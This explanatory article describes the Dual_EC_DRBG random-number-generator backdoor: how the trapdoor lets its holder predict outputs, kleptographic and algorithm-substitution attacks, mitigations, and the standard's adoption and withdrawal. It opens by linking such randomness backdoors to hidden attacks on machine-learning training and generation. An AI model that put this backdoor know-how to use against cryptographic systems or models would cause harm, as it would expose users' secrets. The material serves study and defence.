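# The Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor and hidden control of generative models through their sampling randomness

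## Random number generators, seeds and backdoors

Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, is an algorithm that produces random-looking numbers for use in encryption. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted it as a standard in June 2006 and withdrew it in 2014. The algorithm uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, and whoever chose those points could have kept a secret number that would let them predict all later outputs. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, showed this publicly in August 2007. In September 2013 The New York Times reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had engineered the weakness. In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) call the secret number a "skeleton key". They write that an honest designer would have thrown it away, but that an algorithm of this kind should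 not have one at all.

Machine learning software that generates images and text also uses many random numbers. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) examines the random numbers in machine learning as a possible point of attack, and says researchers have paid little attention to where they come from.

### How a generator works

A computer can collect true randomness from physical sources such as thermal noise, but too slowly for most purposes. Programs therefore rely on a pseudorandom number generator (generator for short), an algorithm that stretches a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The algorithm is deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same sequence from the same seed.

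A generator keeps some values, called its internal state, in memory between outputs. Matsumoto, Saito and colleagues (2006), in *Pseudorandom Number Generation*, describe a generator by two functions. A transition function f turns each state into the next, so s₁ = f(s₀), s₂ = f(s₁) and so on. An output function o turns each state into a number, so the program receives o(s₀), o(s₁), o(s₂) and so on. The seed fixes s₀, which determines all later states and all outputs.

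The linear congruential generator, long the most common design, is simple enough to run by hand. Its transition function multiplies the state by one constant, adds another, and keeps the remainder after division by a third. For example, f(s) could be the remainder of 5s + 3 after division by 16, so the state is always a whole number from 0 to 15. The output could be the state divided by 4 and rounded down, which gives a whole number from 0 to 3. Starting from the seed 7, the first step computes 5 × 7 + 3 = 38, which leaves a remainder of 6, so the new state is 6. The second step computes 5 × 6 + 3 = 33, so the next state is 1.

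| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 7 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

After sixteen steps (the generator's period), the state returns to 7 and the sequence repeats. Each of the four outputs occurs exactly four times per period, so the generator would pass a test that only counted them.

Yet an observer who knows the algorithm but sees only the outputs can soon predict the rest. An output of 1 means the state is 4, 5, 6 or 7. Only 4 and 7 lead to a second 1, and only 7 leads to a 0 after that. Three outputs (1, 1, 0) are therefore enough to identify the seed, and the observer can compute the 2, 2, 2, 1, 3 that follow and every number after them.

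Most programs need something other than small whole numbers, so they convert the generator's output. Dividing the output by the size of its range gives a fraction between 0 and 1. Prabhu and colleagues explain that a program can produce numbers that follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution by taking two such fractions, u₀ and u₁, and computing √(−2 ln u₀) · cos(2πu₁). This is the Box–Muller transform. For example, the fractions 0.5 and 0.125 give about 0.83. The conversion adds no randomness, so anyone who can predict the generator's whole numbers can also predict the Gaussian numbers.

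### Two standards of quality

Much of the work on random number generators has been for simulation. A physicist who models a magnet or a nuclear reaction may draw billions of random numbers, and a flaw in their distribution can distort the result. Matsumoto and colleagues describe a linear congruential generator, a sample in a C language document of the 1980s, that alternated strictly between odd and even numbers. They also describe a popular family of generators that produced wrong results in simulations of the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism. Physicists reported those errors in 1992, 24 years after a mathematician had described the defect that caused them.

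Simulation needs a fast generator whose outputs have the right distribution and whose period is too long to exhaust. Makoto Matsumoto and Takuji Nishimura designed the Mersenne Twister in 1996 and 1997 with these aims. Its state takes up 624 words of memory and its period is 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1, according to Hiroshima University's *What is Mersenne Twister (MT)?*. The designers also proved that its outputs spread evenly in up to 623 dimensions, which rules out the kind of regular lattice that successive outputs of a linear congruential generator form when plotted as points in space.

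Philox, a newer design, suits graphics processors and other chips that do many calculations at once. A conventional generator has to compute its states one after another. *Parallel Random Numbers*, by Salmon, Moraes and colleagues, presented an alternative in 2011 whose state is just a counter. A scrambling function that depends on a key turns the counter value n directly into the nth output, so a thousand processing units can each work on a different stretch of the sequence without waiting for the others. The key serves as the seed. The same key and counter always produce the same number, according to the documentation for *Random123*, the D. E. Shaw Research software library that contains Philox.

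Philox passed BigCrush, a battery of 106 statistical tests that each check whether a sequence departs measurably from the distribution it should follow. Salmon and colleagues note that a single pass shows only that one particular measurement failed to distinguish the output from true randomness. They write that hundreds of passes with no failures give confidence, "but not certainty", that any structure in the output will not affect a simulation.

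Cryptography holds generators to a stricter standard than simulation does, because an adversary actively looks for structure in the output. Nobody should be able to feasibly predict a cryptographic generator's next output from its earlier ones. Formally, no algorithm whose running time is bounded by a polynomial in the input length can predict the next output. Matsumoto and colleagues note that a sequence with this property also passes every statistical test that runs within the same limit, including tests that nobody has yet invented. No one has proved that such generators exist without relying on assumptions, such as that factoring large integers is hard.

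The Mersenne Twister fails this standard despite its excellent statistics. Each output is a lightly scrambled copy of one word of the state, and the scrambling is reversible. Cook (2026), in *Reverse engineering Mersenne Twister with Linear Algebra*, shows how to recover the whole internal state from the outputs, as the observer did above with three small numbers. Hiroshima University's *Mersenne Twister Home Page* warns that the generator is for simulation and is not cryptographically secure "as is", and the Random123 documentation carries a similar warning about Philox. Python uses the Mersenne Twister by default, and its manual describes the generator as one of the most extensively tested in existence but "completely unsuitable for cryptographic purposes".

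Programmers do not always see such warnings. Theo de Raadt, the founder of the OpenBSD operating system, wrote to Python's creator because he was concerned that programmers were using the default generator for passwords and session keys. His complaint led to a formal proposal to change Python's standard library.

The usual objection to using cryptographic generators everywhere is speed, which depends on the hardware. In 2006 Matsumoto and colleagues called cryptographic generators much slower than the ones simulations use. In 2011 Salmon and colleagues found that a generator built from the AES cipher was faster than the fastest conventional ones on processors with built-in AES instructions, though AES was ten times slower without those instructions. On graphics processors, the main hardware for machine learning, Philox was the fastest generator of its quality that they knew of. Prabhu and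 colleagues still judge the overhead of cryptographic constructions too high for machine learning in general, although they want them for privacy protections that depend on secret noise.

### Public numbers and secret numbers

Prediction matters so much in cryptography because the same generator often supplies both secret and public random numbers. Keys must stay secret, but nonces, which are numbers that two parties use only once, are sent in the open, for instance when a browser and a website set up an encrypted connection.

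Suppose a server uses the toy generator above, sends 1, 1, 0 across the network as a nonce, and then draws 2, 2, 2 as a secret key. An eavesdropper who records the nonce can compute the key without attacking the encryption. This is why Bernstein and colleagues say a generator's most important design goal is that nobody should be able to predict any of its outputs from any others. The outputs must therefore reveal nothing about the internal state.

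Even the best algorithm is of little use if an attacker can guess the seed, and the toy generator has only sixteen possible seeds. To make the seed hard to guess, operating systems collect unpredictable data, such as the timing of keystrokes, in a pool and use it to seed a cryptographic generator.

### Backdoors that only their maker can use

A manufacturer who wants to read customers' messages could fix the seed and then recompute every key the device makes. But Infosecurity Magazine's *The Dark Side of Cryptography* points out that anyone who takes the device apart and finds the seed can do the same. Rivals could therefore use the backdoor too, which makes it a poor choice for the manufacturer.

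Adam Young and Moti Yung described a way around this problem at the CRYPTO conference in 1996, and named the field kleptography the following year. Their method uses public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. Computing the private key from the public one is infeasible. A kleptographic attacker builds a public key into the algorithm and keeps the private key secret. When the algorithm runs, it encrypts one of the user's secrets with that public key and puts the result where an outsider expects a random number. Well-encrypted data looks random, so the outsider doesn't notice anything wrong.

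Someone who reads the algorithm line by line will find the public key and may well become suspicious, but still cannot decrypt anything. Young and Yung called the mechanism a "secretly embedded trapdoor with universal protection", where a trapdoor is a secret value that makes a computation easy for its holder and infeasible for everyone else. Russell, Tang and colleagues (2015) note in *Cliptography* that such attacks can work even when the output is indistinguishable from that of an honest version, so watching the device from outside does not help either. In Dual EC, the two published curve points can serve as the embedded public key.

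An algorithm-substitution attack replaces an honest implementation of a cryptographic algorithm with a subverted one whose output looks normal to users but leaks their secrets to the attacker. Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway (2014) named and formally defined the attack in *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance*, and regard it as a special case of kleptography.

Their main definition gives the attacker a secret key hidden in the software, which a skilled reverse engineer could extract and use. Replacing it with a public key prevents this. Dual EC needed no substitution, because a programmer who followed the standard exactly, including its published points, installed any trapdoor those points contained.

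These attacks depend on randomness that nobody can check. A specification may require a program to choose a 128-bit value uniformly at random, but, as Bellare and colleagues observe, someone who sees only the program's output cannot tell whether it did. A deterministic algorithm has one correct output for each input, so a comparison can expose any departure from it. Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2017), in *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective*, proved that an undetectable substitution exists for any cryptographic algorithm with enough randomness in its output, and that none exists for the deterministic parts. The amount of randomness also limits how much an attack can leak, so an encryption program that uses ten random bits per message can leak at most ten bits per message.

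Access to the source code offers limited protection because few people are qualified to review cryptographic software. Berndt and Liśkiewicz cite an accidental flaw in a random number generator in the Debian operating system, which went unnoticed for more than two years even though anyone could read the code.

### From encryption to generative models

A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from an array of Gaussian random numbers, and a language model picks each fragment of text by a weighted random draw. The most common random number generators in machine learning include the Mersenne Twister and Philox, which were designed for simulation. Prabhu and colleagues focus on how an attacker could exploit them during training, for example by reordering the data or weakening the noise that protects private records. Much less is settled about what happens when a finished model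 generates images or text, including whether anything in the Dual EC case applies to the random numbers it draws.

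## How the Dual_EC_DRBG trapdoor works

Dual EC uses arithmetic on an elliptic curve both to update its state and to produce its output. This arithmetic is easy to do and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to undo. The trapdoor lets its holder compute the next state from an output without undoing the arithmetic.

### Points on an elliptic curve

An elliptic curve of the kind used here is the set of pairs (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. The coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a large prime, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by p. The NIST standard offers three such curves for Dual EC. The most widely used is P-256, whose prime is 2²⁵⁶ − 2²²⁴ + 2¹⁹² + 2⁹⁶ − 1, so each coordinate takes 256 bits, or 32 bytes.

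The sum of any two points on the curve is also a point on the curve. *A Security Analysis of the NIST SP 800-90 Elliptic Curve Random Number Generator* (Brown and Gjøsteen, 2007) describes this addition geometrically. A line through the two points meets the curve at a third point, and reversing the sign of that point's y-coordinate gives the sum. Adding k copies of a point P gives the multiple kP.

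A computer can find kP quickly even when k is enormous, by doubling P repeatedly (2P, 4P, 8P and so on) and adding up the multiples it needs. Finding k from P and kP is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. According to *Description of Dual EC*, a page on the Project Bullrun website by Bernstein, Lange and other cryptographers, the effort needed to find k grows exponentially on a well-chosen curve. Much of modern public-key cryptography relies on this difference in difficulty, with k as the private key and kP as the public one.

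### One round of the generator

The standard specifies two points, P and Q, for each curve. P is the curve's usual base point, while Q appears only in the Dual EC specification. The state is a secret number s. To produce a block of output on P-256, the generator does the following:

1. It computes the point sP and takes its x-coordinate, written x(sP), as the new state.
2. It multiplies Q by the new state and takes the x-coordinate of the result.
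3. It drops the top 16 bits of that x-coordinate and outputs the other 240 bits, or 30 bytes.

If a program asks for more than 30 bytes, the generator repeats these steps and joins the blocks together.

The generator starts from a seed s₀. The first state is s₁ = x(s₀P), and the first output comes from the point s₁Q. The second state is s₂ = x(s₁P), and the second output comes from s₂Q. The generator uses s₁ twice. It publishes most of the x-coordinate of s₁Q and keeps the x-coordinate of s₁P as its next secret. An outsider who could compute s₁P from s₁Q would know the next state and could compute every later state and output.

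If P and Q are unrelated random points, the only evident way for the outsider to do this is to first recover s₁ from s₁Q, which means solving a discrete logarithm. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2013) explains in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* that, in a sound design, the attacker would have to solve a new discrete logarithm for every point.

### From the visible value to the hidden one

Now suppose that someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can multiply the visible point by d:

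d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P

The first step works because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, and the second because dQ = P. The x-coordinate of the result is s₂. The holder of d never learns s₁ but doesn't need it, because s₂ is enough to compute all later outputs.

The same identity holds for powers of ordinary whole numbers, which are easier to check by hand. *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators* (Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues, 2015) uses this form for Dual EC, with Qˢ in place of sQ. A toy version has Q = 5 and d = 3, and keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Then 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10, so P = 10.

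Let the current state be 4. The output is 5⁴ = 625, which leaves 4. (That it equals the state is a coincidence.) The next state is 10⁴ = 10,000, which leaves 18. An observer who sees the output 4 and knows that d = 3 computes 4³ = 64, which also leaves 18. The observer has found the hidden state from the visible value, and can go on doing so:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
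| Secret state s | 4 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 3 |
| Visible output 5ˢ | 4 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| Output³, computed with d | 18 | 9 | 20 | 3 | 11 |

Each number in the bottom row is the secret state of the next round. The observer needs only the first column, because the state 18 determines the rest of the table.

Anyone could find d in the toy version by trying 5, 5² and 5³. On P-256, d has roughly 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and no known method comes close to finding the right one. But a designer can choose d first and compute P = dQ in a fraction of a second. If P is already fixed, the designer can instead choose a number e, publish Q = eP, and compute d as the inverse of e. In the toy version, with P fixed at 10, the designer could choose e = 15, which gives Q = 5 because 10¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 5. The inverse of 15 is d = 3, because powers of 5 repeat after 22 steps and 3 × 15 = 45 is one more than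 a multiple of 22.

Such a d exists for every choice of P and Q, because each of these curves has a prime number of points, which makes every point a multiple of every other (leaving aside the zero point). The existence of d therefore does not show that the designer knew it. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, Shumow and Ferguson (2007) said they did not know how Q had been chosen, and so could not tell whether the designer knew d. They also said they were not alleging that NIST had put in a back door on purpose.

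Schneier (2007) pointed out in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* that neither NIST nor anyone else could prove that nobody held the number d. Someone who had d could prove it by publishing it, but someone who didn't have it could not prove that. Schneier added that the design was fragile even if the designer was honest, because every user of the standard points relied on the same unknown number, and solving one discrete logarithm would expose them all.

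### Guessing the missing bits

The attacker sees 240 bits of the x-coordinate of s₁Q and tries all 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values of the other 16. For each resulting x, the attacker computes x³ + ax + b and checks whether it is a square. If it isn't, no point on the curve has that x-coordinate. About half the values fail, which leaves some 32,000 candidates. Each candidate is the x-coordinate of two points that differ only in the sign of y, but both lead to the same next state, so the attacker can use either.

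The attacker then multiplies each candidate by d, takes the x-coordinate as a possible next state, and computes the output that state would produce. The right candidate is the one whose output matches the victim's next output. In *The basic back door*, Project Bullrun estimates that on P-256 this requires an average of about 2¹⁵ trial values and 2¹⁵ point multiplications. An ordinary desktop computer can do this quickly.

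Shumow and Ferguson tested the procedure on P-256. They did not know d for the published points, so they chose their own secret d and replaced Q with a point computed from it. They then gave their program 32 bytes of output, one full block plus two bytes of the next. In every experiment, this was enough to identify the internal state uniquely. The experiments showed that the trapdoor works for whoever generated the points, but not whether anyone knew d for the points in the standard.

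The amount of computation needed depends almost entirely on how many bits the generator cuts off. Each additional bit it cut off would double the number of candidates. It cuts off similarly few bits with the two larger curves, P-384 and P-521, which produce blocks of 46 and 63 bytes.

### What the March 2007 revision changed

The standard lets a program supply additional input, such as the time, a counter or fresh randomness, when it asks for random numbers. The generator uses a hash function to scramble this input, whatever its length, into a short fixed-length value. It then combines that value with the state by XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ.

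In the first version of the standard, from June 2006, this feature often disabled the trapdoor, and it could do so even when the attacker knew the input. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* explains why. Write H for the hashed input and ⊕ for XOR. After an output from s₁Q, the two versions continue as follows:

| Step | June 2006 | March 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra update | none | s₂ = x(s₁P) |
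| Mix in the input | t = s₁ ⊕ H | t = s₂ ⊕ H |
| Compute the state for the next output | x(tP) | x(tP) |

The holder of d can turn s₁Q into s₁P but still does not know s₁. In the 2006 version, the next state depends on (s₁ ⊕ H)P. If the generator had used ordinary addition instead of XOR (⊕), the attacker could have computed HP and added it to s₁P. But XOR adds bits without carrying, so 5 ⊕ 3 is 6, while 5 + 3 is 8. The attacker would have to guess where the carries fall, which depends on the unknown bits of s₁.

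The revision added one more update at the end of each request. The attacker can now compute s₂ directly from s₁P, as in the basic version, and then easily mix in a known or guessed H. Additional input that the attacker cannot guess still hinders the attack, so a program that supplied plenty of fresh randomness with each request remained protected.

The 2006 trapdoor was also usable when a program asked for more than 30 bytes at once. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the generator mixes in additional input only at the start of a request, so such a request would produce two or more blocks in a row with no input mixed in between. An attacker who saw those blocks could recover the state, but would have to guess the additional inputs to later requests to predict their output.

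NIST gave a different reason for the change. Elaine Barker, one of the standard's two listed authors, announced that a step had been "inadvertently omitted" and that the generator needed it for backtracking resistance, which prevents an attacker who steals the current state from working out earlier outputs. The 2006 version did have a small gap of this kind, because anyone who obtained s₁ could compute s₁Q and with it the latest output, but outputs before that one were safe.

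Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler fix, in which the generator produces the output first, then mixes in the additional input and updates the state. That would have closed the gap with less computation, and the trapdoor still would not have worked against programs that used additional input with every block. Project Bullrun says it is unclear whether anyone made the actual change to repair the trapdoor, although it had that effect.

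### The output bias is a separate flaw

In 2006, more than a year before Shumow and Ferguson's talk, Kristian Gjøsteen, and then Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, showed that Dual EC's outputs are slightly but measurably biased. This bias does not depend on d, and anyone can detect it.

The generator's output is biased because some 240-bit blocks correspond to more points on P-256 than others. A block corresponds to every point whose x-coordinate ends in it. The average is 65,536 points per block, with a standard deviation of about 256. The generator behaves as if it picked a point at random and published the last 240 bits of its x-coordinate, so blocks with more points come up more often.

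Schoenmakers and Sidorenko (2006), in *Cryptanalysis of the Dual Elliptic Curve Pseudorandom Generator*, turned this into a test. They count the points for a block and guess that it came from Dual EC if the count exceeds 65,536. They generated 1.32 million blocks and found an average count of 65,537, one more than for truly random strings. A guess from one block is right about 50.078 percent of the time. With 4,000 blocks, accuracy rises to about 54.9 percent, and the calculation took two and a half hours on an ordinary PC of the time. Gjøsteen's version of the attack predicts the next bit with an advantage of 0.0011 over chance.

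Whether such a small bias matters depends on how the generator is used. Brown and Gjøsteen estimated that the best possible test on one block has an advantage of about 1/641, which works out to the same 50.078 percent. They argued that this does little harm when the output is used for keys or nonces, since an attacker who can tell that a key came from Dual EC still cannot guess it. But they considered the generator unsafe for stream ciphers, which hide a message by combining it directly with the generator's output. Green called the bias "a hanging offense" for a cryptographic generator.

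The bias also undercut the main argument for including Dual EC in the standard. The generator was up to a thousand times slower than its alternatives, so a designer would choose it only if it came with a mathematical proof of security, and NIST published no such proof.

Brown and Gjøsteen gave a security proof that assumes three problems are hard. Two concern the points before truncation, and they thought both were hard. The third is distinguishing a truncated x-coordinate from random bits, which turned out to be feasible when the generator drops only 16 bits. Their proof also requires Q to be random, because an adversary who knows a d with dQ = P can recover the secret state from the output. Since NIST had not explained where Q came from, nobody could check that the proof applied to the generator in the standard.

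The bias and the trapdoor have a common cause, since a generator that dropped many more bits would have neither in practice. An observer with enough output can measure the bias, but no statistical test can detect whether someone holds the trapdoor. With the same points and seed, Dual EC produces the same numbers whether or not anyone knows d. The points don't reveal this either, because picking e at random and publishing Q = eP is as likely to produce any given point as picking Q at random.

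### Verifiable points, shorter outputs and hashing

The most direct remedy is to choose Q so that nobody could know d. The designer publishes a seed, hashes it, and uses the result as the x-coordinate of Q. Anyone can repeat the calculation. Because the designer cannot control the hash's output, they cannot make Q equal a known multiple of P.

The Canadian company Certicom described this method in a patent application. Bernstein and colleagues quote the application's condition that P must also be verifiable or already established. Otherwise the designer could generate Q honestly, choose d, and publish P = dQ.

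NIST included a procedure for generating verifiable points in an appendix to the standard, but advised against using it "to avoid using potentially weak points". The standard also required the original points in any product that needed certification under FIPS 140-2, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Schneier guessed that most implementers wouldn't bother to generate new points, and John Kelsey of NIST later said that, as far as he and his colleagues knew, nobody had.

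Verifiable points remove the designer's advantage but not the bias, which depends only on the truncation. Solving one discrete logarithm would also still compromise every user who shares the same Q. Shumow and Ferguson suggested avoiding this problem by choosing a new random Q for each instance of the generator.

They also suggested shorter outputs. Research on extracting random bits from curve points indicated that dropping about half of the x-coordinate was reasonable. On P-256 the attacker would then have to try 2¹²⁸ values instead of 2¹⁶, which is infeasible even for someone who knows d. The change would also nearly eliminate the bias, which Brown and Gjøsteen estimated halves with every two additional bits dropped. But the generator was already very slow, and it would need almost twice as many rounds to produce the same amount of output. Schoenmakers and Sidorenko warned that shorter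 blocks would stop their own attack but would not prove that no other attack existed.

A user may be unable to change the generator, for example because it sits inside proprietary hardware or a standard requires it. Dodis and colleagues examine the case where such a user processes the output instead. The obvious method is to hash each block before using it. This makes sense against Dual EC as published, because the trapdoor works only with most of an x-coordinate, which the hash conceals.

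This protection fails if the designer knows in advance which hash function the user will apply. Dodis and colleagues construct a generator that encrypts a secret state with the designer's public key and leaks the result one bit at a time. To leak a 1, it draws candidate blocks until it finds one whose hash begins with 1, then releases that block. This takes two draws on average. The encrypted bits look random, so the released blocks do too. After enough outputs, the designer can reassemble the encrypted state, decrypt it and predict all later output. The same method works against truncation and any other fixed way of processing the output. Someone reading the generator's specification would probably question the purpose of the loop, but someone who saw only the output could not detect it.

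A salt, a random value that the user adds to the input of every hash, does help. If the user chooses the salt after the designer has finished the generator, the designer cannot have built the generator to steer the hashes. Dodis and colleagues prove that this works even if the attacker later learns the salt, assuming the hash function behaves like an ideal random one. They also give a proof under a different assumption about the hash function. The user still needs a little randomness that the designer could not have predicted. According to its abstract, Northeastern University's *Immunizing Backdoored PRGs* proves that several simpler methods, including XOR, fail in the setting it considers.

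### A trapdoor generator is a form of public-key encryption

The Dual EC trapdoor relies on an identity also used in ElGamal encryption, a long-established public-key method. In ElGamal, the recipient has a private key d and publishes the points Q and P = dQ. A sender picks a random number s, transmits sQ, and uses sP as a secret key to encrypt a message. The recipient multiplies sQ by d to get the same key, since d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

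Dual EC does this too, except that it truncates the output. The output is what the sender would transmit, and the next state comes from what would be the secret key. In effect, the generator encrypts its next state so that whoever holds d can decrypt it, and publishes the ciphertext as random numbers.

Dodis and colleagues generalize this backdoor beyond Dual_EC_DRBG. They define a backdoored generator as one with a public key and a secret key. Anyone who has only the public key must be unable to distinguish its output from random bits, while someone with the secret key can distinguish the output or even predict it. They prove that such generators exist if and only if there is public-key encryption whose ciphertexts look like random bits.

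One direction of the proof generalises Dual EC by turning any suitable encryption scheme into a backdoored generator, with each ciphertext as the output and the key inside it as the next state. For the other direction, suppose that Alice has a backdoored generator and its secret key. Bob can send her a 1 by running the generator on a fresh seed and sending the output, or a 0 by sending truly random bits. Alice can use the secret key to tell the two apart, but an eavesdropper cannot. She may sometimes be wrong, so the full proof adds repetition to make the message reliable.

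The trapdoor did not require the bias in Dual EC's output. With a better way of converting points into bits, a designer could have built a generator with the same kind of trapdoor and a proof that nobody without the key can distinguish its output from random. Such a proof does not rule out a trapdoor, because it covers only adversaries who lack the key.

*Backdoors in Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Degabriele, Paterson and colleagues, 2016) shows that a trapdoor can be considerably stronger than the one in Dual EC, which lets its holder compute only later outputs. The paper constructs generators whose trapdoor lets its holder recover the initial state from a single output, and so compute every output before and after it. These generators still protect past outputs from someone who steals the current state but doesn't have the trapdoor.

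A trapdoor can survive regular injections of fresh randomness, even though the designer cannot predict them. Degabriele and colleagues built a generator that hides encrypted snapshots of its earlier states in its output, so the holder of the key can, with some probability, recover numbers from before several such injections. They also proved that the size of the generator's state limits how many earlier states the attacker can recover this way, and a small state leaves little room for snapshots. Their result does not cover states after a future injection.

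Nobody knows how to build public-key encryption from hash functions or block ciphers alone. Because trapdoored generators are linked to public-key encryption, Degabriele and colleagues consider a generator less likely to contain a trapdoor if it is built only from these components. The other three generators in NIST's 2006 standard were of that type, and all were far faster than Dual EC.

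## How the standard was adopted, doubted, exploited and withdrawn

The NSA designed Dual EC and proposed it for standards that its own staff were helping to write. According to Green's *The Strange Story of “Extended Random”* and earlier posts on the same blog, some members of the committee that drafted the American standard knew by January 2005 that a backdoor was possible, about seventeen months before NIST adopted the generator. The public learned of the possibility in 2007, and many accounts wrongly credit two Microsoft researchers with discovering it that August.

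### One text in three standards

The first of these standards came from a banking committee of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation. The committee began work on random number generation around 1998, under the name X9.82, but made little progress for years. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who joined in 2003, wrote in his December 2013 slides, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, that the work became mainly a US government project run by NIST and the NSA, with some help from the NSA's Canadian counterpart. In parallel, NIST wrote its own standard, SP 800-90, with nearly the same text. It did so partly because ANSI's documents were not public, which made it hard to get comments from academics.

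By the summer of 2003, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had almost finished a separate standard that did not include Dual EC. Bernstein and colleagues found that 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved the draft. Only the United States objected to the whole document. It supplied a 153-page replacement based on the ANSI draft, which included Dual EC and the same points P and Q that NIST later published. The standard that ISO issued in 2005 included Dual EC. The text in the ANSI, NIST and ISO standards came from one group of drafters, so the generator's presence in all three was not evidence that three organisations had examined it independently.

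Outsiders had one early chance to look at Dual EC, when NIST got special permission to post ANSI's June draft before a public workshop in July 2004. NIST took the draft down afterwards. Several NSA employees took part in the workshop, but Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented Dual EC. He acknowledged that it was slow and said it offered "increased assurance" in return. None of the workshop documents named a designer.

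### The question about Q

On 27 October 2004, Kelsey emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson answered within half an hour that Q was "in essence" the public key for some random private key. He added that one could also generate Q the way the curve's standard base point had been chosen, but the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

The private key in Johnson's answer is the number e from which a designer can compute the trapdoor d. The alternative the NSA had blocked would have made it much harder for anyone to know that number. NIST therefore had a written description of both the problem and the remedy twenty months before it adopted the standard. NIST released the exchange in 2014, when Kelsey said he had missed the significance of Johnson's answer.

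Kelsey's notes in an internal draft suggest why. Beside a passage on generators of this type, he wrote that he had reached the limit of his competence and asked for help from colleagues or "one of the NSA guys" with a background in number theory. NIST was relying on the NSA, which had supplied the generator, to judge whether it was sound.

### What committee members knew in 2005

Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, who took part in the ANSI discussions, understood the mathematics. In January 2005 Certicom filed a provisional patent application naming them as inventors, titled *Verifiably Trapdoor-Free Elliptic Curve Random Number Generation*. They described the trapdoor, ways to prevent it and ways to use it. For instance, law enforcement agents could hold the secret number as an "escrow key", a spare key for reading encrypted traffic. They also pointed out that web encryption begins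 with an unencrypted exchange of random values, which the holder of such a key needs.

Brown and Vanstone apparently did not report the problem to ANSI. Brown wrote years later that he had tried to make the possibility public "at first quietly", through the patent and a remark in a March 2006 paper. He had expected others to publicize it more loudly, which would make the committee and NIST withdraw the default points.

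The US patent office sends applications that might affect national security to defence agencies, and by April 2005 it had referred this one to the Department of Defense. The department recommended in February 2006 against keeping it secret. The World Intellectual Property Organization published the full international application on 27 July 2006, a month after NIST adopted Dual EC. A clear explanation of the backdoor was therefore online for more than a year before Shumow and Ferguson's talk, but hardly anyone noticed it until December 2013.

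Niels Ferguson, who later gave that talk with Dan Shumow, reported the attack to ANSI in 2005, according to Kelsey. The NSA replied that it had generated P and Q "in a secure, classified way". It wanted devices that already used these points to be eligible for government certification, and said it would be reasonable to let other users generate their own.

Kelsey's slides record the committee's reaction as "Didn't seem like a real threat". Kelsey wrote that the obvious response would have been to generate new points verifiably and make them the default. But at least one vendor had already built a product with the original points, so the committee kept those and made new points optional.

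The option was of little use because certified products still had to use the original points, a rule already in the June 2004 draft. Bernstein and colleagues argue that NIST could have met the NSA's stated request by recommending a new, verifiable Q and still allowing the old one for existing devices. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that he had told the drafters that nobody else would use such a slow and ugly generator, and that they could let anyone else put in any parameters they wanted. The certification rule stopped many users from choosing their own parameters, and Bernstein and colleagues know of no public comment from the NSA on it.

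### Adoption in June 2006

NIST published a draft of SP 800-90 on 16 December 2005 and gave the public six and a half weeks to comment. Gjøsteen sent NIST his paper on the output bias in March 2006, and Schoenmakers and Sidorenko followed with their own paper in May. All three objected to the generator as drafted.

Both also came after the deadline of 1 February, and neither appears in the collection of public comments NIST later put online. But NIST acted on other comments it received late, from an engineer at Pitney Bowes on 3 February and from Johnson on 31 March, and it was still editing the text in May. It adopted the standard in June without correcting the bias. These outside reviewers had not raised the possibility of a backdoor, but much shorter outputs would have closed it too.

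The standard lists two authors, Barker and Kelsey, who both worked for NIST. As far as Bernstein and colleagues know, no document published at the time identified the NSA as the source of Dual EC. Readers therefore lacked the strongest reason to suspect the unexplained points, which was that an agency whose job includes intercepting communications had chosen them.

### NIST's refusal to withdraw it

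Shumow and Ferguson presented the attack in August 2007 at the CRYPTO conference's rump session, an evening of short informal talks. In November Schneier publicised it in *Wired* and advised readers not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. He was puzzled that the NSA had insisted on the generator, because it was too slow for anyone to choose willingly and the trapdoor was "public, and rather obvious".

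NIST replied to Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone had, or would ever have, the secret numbers, so it was not withdrawing the algorithm. The lack of evidence was a weak reason to keep it, because nobody can tell from the points or the output whether anyone has d. The standard's drafters also knew more than the public, because the NSA had told them that it generated the points by a classified method.

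By the end of 2007, most cryptographers outside government considered the matter closed. They assumed nobody would use a generator that was slow, biased and known to allow a hidden backdoor.

### Certified products and RSA's default

Dozens of commercial cryptographic libraries included Dual EC. Project Bullrun's *Exploitability in TLS* reports hundreds of certified implementations. Most of these products probably never ran Dual EC. According to Green, most vendors had certified it simply because they used a certified version of the free encryption library OpenSSL that included it. At least one vendor had certified no generator except Dual EC.

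The most important exception was BSAFE, a library that RSA Security sold to other software makers. RSA had made Dual EC the default in BSAFE in 2004, before any of the three standards was final. Developers who used BSAFE without choosing a generator got Dual EC, and many may not have known it.

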